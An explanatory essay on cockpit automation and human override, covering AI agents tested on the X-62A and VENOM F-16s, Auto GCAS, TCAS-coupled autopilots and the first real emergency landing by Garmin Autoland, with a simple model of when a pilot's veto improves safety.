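The dogfights left out much of what a combat aircraft would face. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points to the lack of real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. Later projects have begun to fill some of these gaps. Aerospace America reports that in 2025 students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, in which agents learned to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then flew the X-62A. Lockheed Martin said in a statement in The Aviationist (2026) that engineers tested software updates within hours.

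In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards other aircraft. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In the earlier dogfights, human operators had locked onto the target while the agent flew (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Without that step, the safety pilot also has to check whether the agent has read its sensor correctly, because an agent that misreads it could turn smoothly towards the wrong place while staying within limits on speed, load and altitude.

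A parallel project that month tested an agent from an outside supplier and stronger safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The X-62A is due to get a radar next.

The Air Force is also converting ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM, for which it originally planned six aircraft. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first has now flown, two years after the modifications began. DARPA (2026) says the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot change between human and AI control with one switch. Its announcement does not mention an equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips. Without one, the pilot would have to rely more on the switch and might take over the aircraft in whatever attitude the agent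 had left it.

DARPA plans to use these jets to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range, and eventually to let pilots direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI. A pilot directing a team would have to divide attention between several agents while flying or fighting, and the uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot to switch an agent off.

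## Automatic collision avoidance and emergency landing

The safety trips on the X-62A take control from software and return it to a pilot. Some systems already in service instead take control from a pilot who may act too late or be unable to act. One pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, another makes an Airbus autopilot avoid other aircraft, and Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft whose pilot has stopped responding. All three are conventional automation without machine learning, and a pilot can override each of them.

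### Pulling up an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high g, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. AFRL, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them, and the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014.

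Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at that moment, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. As long as the path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing. According to Janes, Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to act, takes control only if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Guardrails on the X-62A used a similar prediction but phased in their corrections gradually, instead of waiting and then taking over completely.

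A simple calculation shows why it can't wait for a pilot's approval. For a jet diving at speed *v* and angle γ, which pulls up with a load factor of *n*, the height lost in the recovery is roughly

*h* = *v*² × (1 − cos γ) / (*g* × (*n* − 1))

A jet in a 45° dive at 250 m/s (about 490 knots) loses about 470 m of height during a 5 g pull-up. Before the pull-up it descends 177 m every second, so giving the pilot three seconds to review the manoeuvre would use another 530 m. The review would have to start at about 1,000 m, whereas the system can act on its own at 470 m. Pilots attacking a ground target may dive below 1,000 m on purpose, and the system avoids interfering with them by acting late.

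The Air Force's Air Combat Command lists the requirement that the system activate only when it must ahead of the requirement that it prevent collisions. This order is sensible because if the system fails to prevent a crash, the pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it. An unnecessary pull-up, however, could ruin an attack or send the jet into another aircraft, and pilots would soon want to switch the system off.

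Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS made its first save during a steep strafing attack, activating "at the very last possible second". Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later save of a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness. By late 2024, the system had saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Before it entered service, the Air Force had expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk.

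Calling an event a "save" means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is more reliable than usual here because the system activates so late that the pilot has almost no time left to recover alone. The number of saves does not give a success rate because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL, which developed the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent an estimated 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind.

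Defence Blog mentions a pilot override but doesn't describe the control. An unconscious pilot can't use it, and a pilot who cancelled a correct recovery would probably hit the ground. The override is useful mainly if the system has the wrong position or terrain data, and it would not help if the system failed to act. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warns that Auto GCAS depends on data from the jet's mission computer and would not work if that computer failed.

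The same article reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot fainted during a hard manoeuvre. His jet, which did not have Auto GCAS, fell from 20,000 ft to 6,000 ft before repeated radio calls from his wingman woke him. Taiwan plans to finish fitting the system to its F-16s by the end of 2027. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

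### Orders to climb or descend

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It issues a traffic advisory to warn the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that, for example, one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

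This coordination fails if one crew doesn't follow its TCAS order. In July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had ordered one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, as their own TCAS had ordered. Aviation authorities then decided that TCAS orders take precedence over a controller's instructions, as Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) recounts.

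#### How well pilots follow the orders

A typical TCAS order is to climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second, and the system is designed for pilots who start to respond within five seconds. Each further second of delay reduces separation by about 25 ft. A pilot who goes the wrong way at the same rate loses 50 ft of separation per second compared with one who obeys.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, checked 1,176 orders against radar recordings from more than nine million flight hours in busy European airspace. They used two methods. The strict one compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the ordered speed. The other allows five seconds for the pilot to react and takes account of how quickly an aircraft can accelerate. If an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft per minute receives an order to climb,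 and the pilot responds exactly as TCAS expects, its vertical speed after eight seconds is about

−1,500 + 3 × 483 ≈ −50 ft per minute

The aircraft is still descending slightly, although the pilot has done everything right.

| Result | 8 s after the order | 12 s after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, method that allows for acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |
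| Followed too weakly, same method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

Pilots did worst when TCAS instructed them to climb or descend, following no more than 33% of these instructions correctly by either method. Under the more lenient method, about 40% of the responses were too weak and about 5% went the wrong way. FlightGlobal reports that 22% went the wrong way, apparently based on an earlier edition of the study. The 5% figure is more credible because Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many responses as going the wrong way, though they want data from the aircraft to confirm this.

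Radar can't show why a pilot disobeyed an order from TCAS. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots did not follow 15% of orders, most often because they could see the other aircraft. That can be a good reason, since the pilot may have information that TCAS lacks. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or may not realise that the other crew has received an order that depends on theirs.

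#### Giving the order to the autopilot

Airbus responded by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory arms a TCAS mode in the autopilot, and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 ft per minute inside the range that TCAS allows. This keeps the needle on the vertical speed display clearly in the green zone, so the pilot can easily check that the aircraft is complying. When the danger has passed, the autopilot steers the aircraft back towards the altitude the pilot had selected.

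An autopilot can fly an avoidance manoeuvre more gently than a pilot who reacts late, because it can start immediately. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from a European air traffic research programme, accepts an automatic response that moves the aircraft as far as a 0.15 g manoeuvre begun after three seconds. TCAS is designed for a pilot who begins a 0.25 g manoeuvre after five seconds.

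The pilot can stop the manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot or selecting another mode. But SESAR Joint Undertaking would not let the crew switch off the automatic response in advance while TCAS continues to issue orders. A crew who don't intend to follow orders should set TCAS to give traffic advisories only. Other aircraft then treat that crew's aircraft as unequipped and do not rely on its cooperation. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, wants pilots to be able to disengage the autopilot both before and during a manoeuvre. The two positions are compatible if the pilot then flies the order by hand.

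With the autopilot connected to TCAS, the aircraft follows an order even if the pilot freezes, whereas an older aircraft relies on the pilot to carry it out. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of orders. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence, but some of those crews may have been too surprised to intervene. The result is useful either way, because TCAS depends more on a prompt response than on the pilot's confidence.

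Pilots who fly aircraft both with and without the connection face a new risk. On an aircraft without it, they must disconnect the autopilot and follow the order by hand, as IATA instructs. If they leave the autopilot on out of habit, nobody follows the order. Airbus says mixed fleets are not a problem, because the mode display shows whether the TCAS mode is armed. Pilots can overlook such a label, as the crew of flight 1951 did, although here the procedure requires them to read it aloud.

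#### Unwanted orders

TCAS does not take into account that an aircraft is about to level off. If two aircraft are heading for adjacent altitudes, one from above and one from below, TCAS may predict a collision even though the crews' plans would keep them apart. "Level off" orders made up 65% of the avoidance orders in the European study, though not all of them were unnecessary. Airbus has added a function that slows the climb or descent earlier when a traffic advisory appears close to the selected altitude, which removes the need for many of these orders. IFALPA wants automatic avoidance switched off below 1,500 ft above the ground, to prevent unwanted manoeuvres during take-off and landing.

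Pilots can also lose this protection without meaning to. In two weeks of radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, 0.6% of the total, on which TCAS was set to give traffic advisories only. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The screen still shows surrounding traffic in that mode, so a crew may not notice that TCAS will no longer give instructions for avoiding it.

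### Autoland in Colorado

Many small aircraft have only one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers may not be able to land. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, is meant for this situation. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* explains that anyone on board can start it by pressing a red button. It can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot appears incapacitated.

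Autoland then selects an airport. BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* lists distance and runway length as factors. Autoland flies there, announces the emergency by radio and lands. A pilot can deactivate it at any point. Unlike Auto GCAS, which controls the jet for a few seconds, Autoland may fly for a long time and makes several decisions the pilot would normally make.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 ft. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland and a related emergency descent mode engaged automatically because of the cabin pressure, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew the aircraft there.

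In one automated call, Autoland reported "pilot incapacitation" and gave a landing time 19 minutes away, but both pilots were conscious. According to the operator, they chose to leave Autoland on while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The aircraft landed safely. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 ft, low enough for a crew to manage without cabin pressure.

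Garmin confirmed the landing and called it the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in a real emergency. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", but did not explain how, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use* (2025). The FAA was still investigating when SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* appeared. The account of what the pilots decided and why therefore comes from their employer, which has an interest in presenting their actions as deliberate.

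If that account is right, the decision was reasonable. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, and the pilots could not be sure their masks would keep working. An impaired pilot is poorly placed to decide whether to take over from a machine that is flying well. The pilots also had many minutes to change their minds and little to do but monitor, and people monitor best when they have no other task. The case for taking over was that Autoland had never completed a real emergency landing and the aircraft had two trained pilots.

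#### An all-or-nothing override

The operator describes Autoland as "binary (all-or-nothing)" and gives this as one reason the pilots left it on. They could not, for example, keep the automatic descent but choose a different airport. To change one decision, they had to take back control of the whole flight, in bad weather and with an unexplained fault. Having to take over everything discourages a pilot from correcting a small mistake, even if the override works perfectly.

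The false report of incapacitation was such a mistake. The system had inferred the pilots' condition from the cabin pressure, and controllers had to plan for incapacitated pilots. The operator says the pilots tried to communicate as far as the system's constraints allowed, which suggests Autoland made it harder for them to correct the message. The mistake caused little harm here, because controllers clear the way for an emergency whether or not the pilot is conscious. But a crew should be able to tell controllers they are conscious without switching off the system that is landing their aircraft. A button marked "crew conscious" would be enough to change the broadcast.

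Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counts the Colorado flight as the only recorded real-world activation. One success is very weak statistical evidence, because Autoland could easily have succeeded in its first emergency even if it would fail in most. The case for relying on it depends much more on its certification tests.

### When a person makes the outcome worse

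These systems raise an objection to the idea that a person should always be able to override a machine. An override lets the pilot correct the machine's errors, but also lets the pilot cancel or oppose a correct action. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's action is wrong, *c* the chance that the pilot cancels a wrong action, and *f* the chance that the pilot cancels a right one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the override improves safety only when

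*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the pilot would cancel 90% of the machine's wrong actions and 5% of its right ones. The override then helps only if more than about 1 in 19 of the machine's actions are wrong. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the override helps only if the pilot cancels fewer than about 1 in 1,100 of the right ones.

The 5% is close to the rate at which pilots flew in the wrong direction when told to climb or descend, but the comparison is loose. Those pilots were flying by hand, and a pilot who has to disconnect an autopilot first may make fewer such errors. The two kinds of error may also not be equally harmful, since crews could ignore most TCAS orders without colliding, while a false pull-up in an F-16 may or may not do harm. Still, the inequality explains why an override can be harmful even when pilots are much better than chance at spotting the machine's mistakes, because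 they have many more opportunities to interfere with a correct action than to stop a wrong one.

The usual reply is that the conclusion doesn't extend to machines in general, because these systems have narrow tasks and explicit triggers. Auto GCAS only has to detect whether the jet is about to hit the ground, and TCAS only deals with nearby traffic. Engineers can test such a task thoroughly and estimate *p*. An AI system that chooses headings and altitudes throughout a flight has a much wider task, and nobody may know how often it will be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A pilot's veto is more useful when *p* is high or unknown.

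This reply is mostly right, but besides a narrow task, the machine needs a reliable trigger and the relevant information. MCAS also had a narrow task and an explicit trigger, but a single faulty sensor could activate it until Boeing changed it to compare two. Auto GCAS often has better information about the ground than a disoriented pilot. TCAS receives the other aircraft's altitude and the instructions given to its crew, but has no information about either crew's plan to level off. Autoland had no information that the pilots in Colorado were awake.

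Designers also have options between a full override and none. They can make the machine's action the default, as Airbus did, so that opposing it takes a deliberate step. They can prevent crews from disabling the system in advance, or have it act so late that it rarely conflicts with a competent pilot. Each of these measures reduces *f* and leaves the pilot a way to stop a malfunction.

### Acting without asking first

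Safeguarded systems at EASA's Level 3A may act without a person checking every decision, but the three systems here need different justifications for doing so. Auto GCAS has the strongest justification because it waits until the pilot has almost no time left to recover the aircraft, which leaves no time for a review. Its action is short, the alternative is nearly always a fatal crash, and the pilot gets the aircraft back in a safe climb.

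TCAS usually gives a pilot enough time to respond, so lack of time is a weaker reason to automate the response. The case for automation depends on evidence that many pilots respond too weakly or too late, and that another aircraft's safety depends on their response. If better training brought manual responses close to the response TCAS is designed around, much of that case would no longer hold.

Autoland made its radio call near Denver 19 minutes before the planned landing, which is ample time for a conscious pilot to review its plan. Letting it act alone is justified only by the assumption that nobody on board can fly. It should therefore keep checking whether someone can, and give any pilot who responds an easy way to change the plan as well as cancel it.

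In each case, people review the action before the flight, when they set the trigger, test the manoeuvre and decide how many false activations to accept. That works for an action they can specify in advance. When an AI system sends a new heading in cruise, there is usually no crash seconds away or incapacitated pilot to justify skipping the pilot's approval. Designers could argue for letting the system fly one narrowly defined emergency manoeuvre, such as a climb away from terrain, without approval and explain it afterwards, while its ordinary commands still waited for the pilot.
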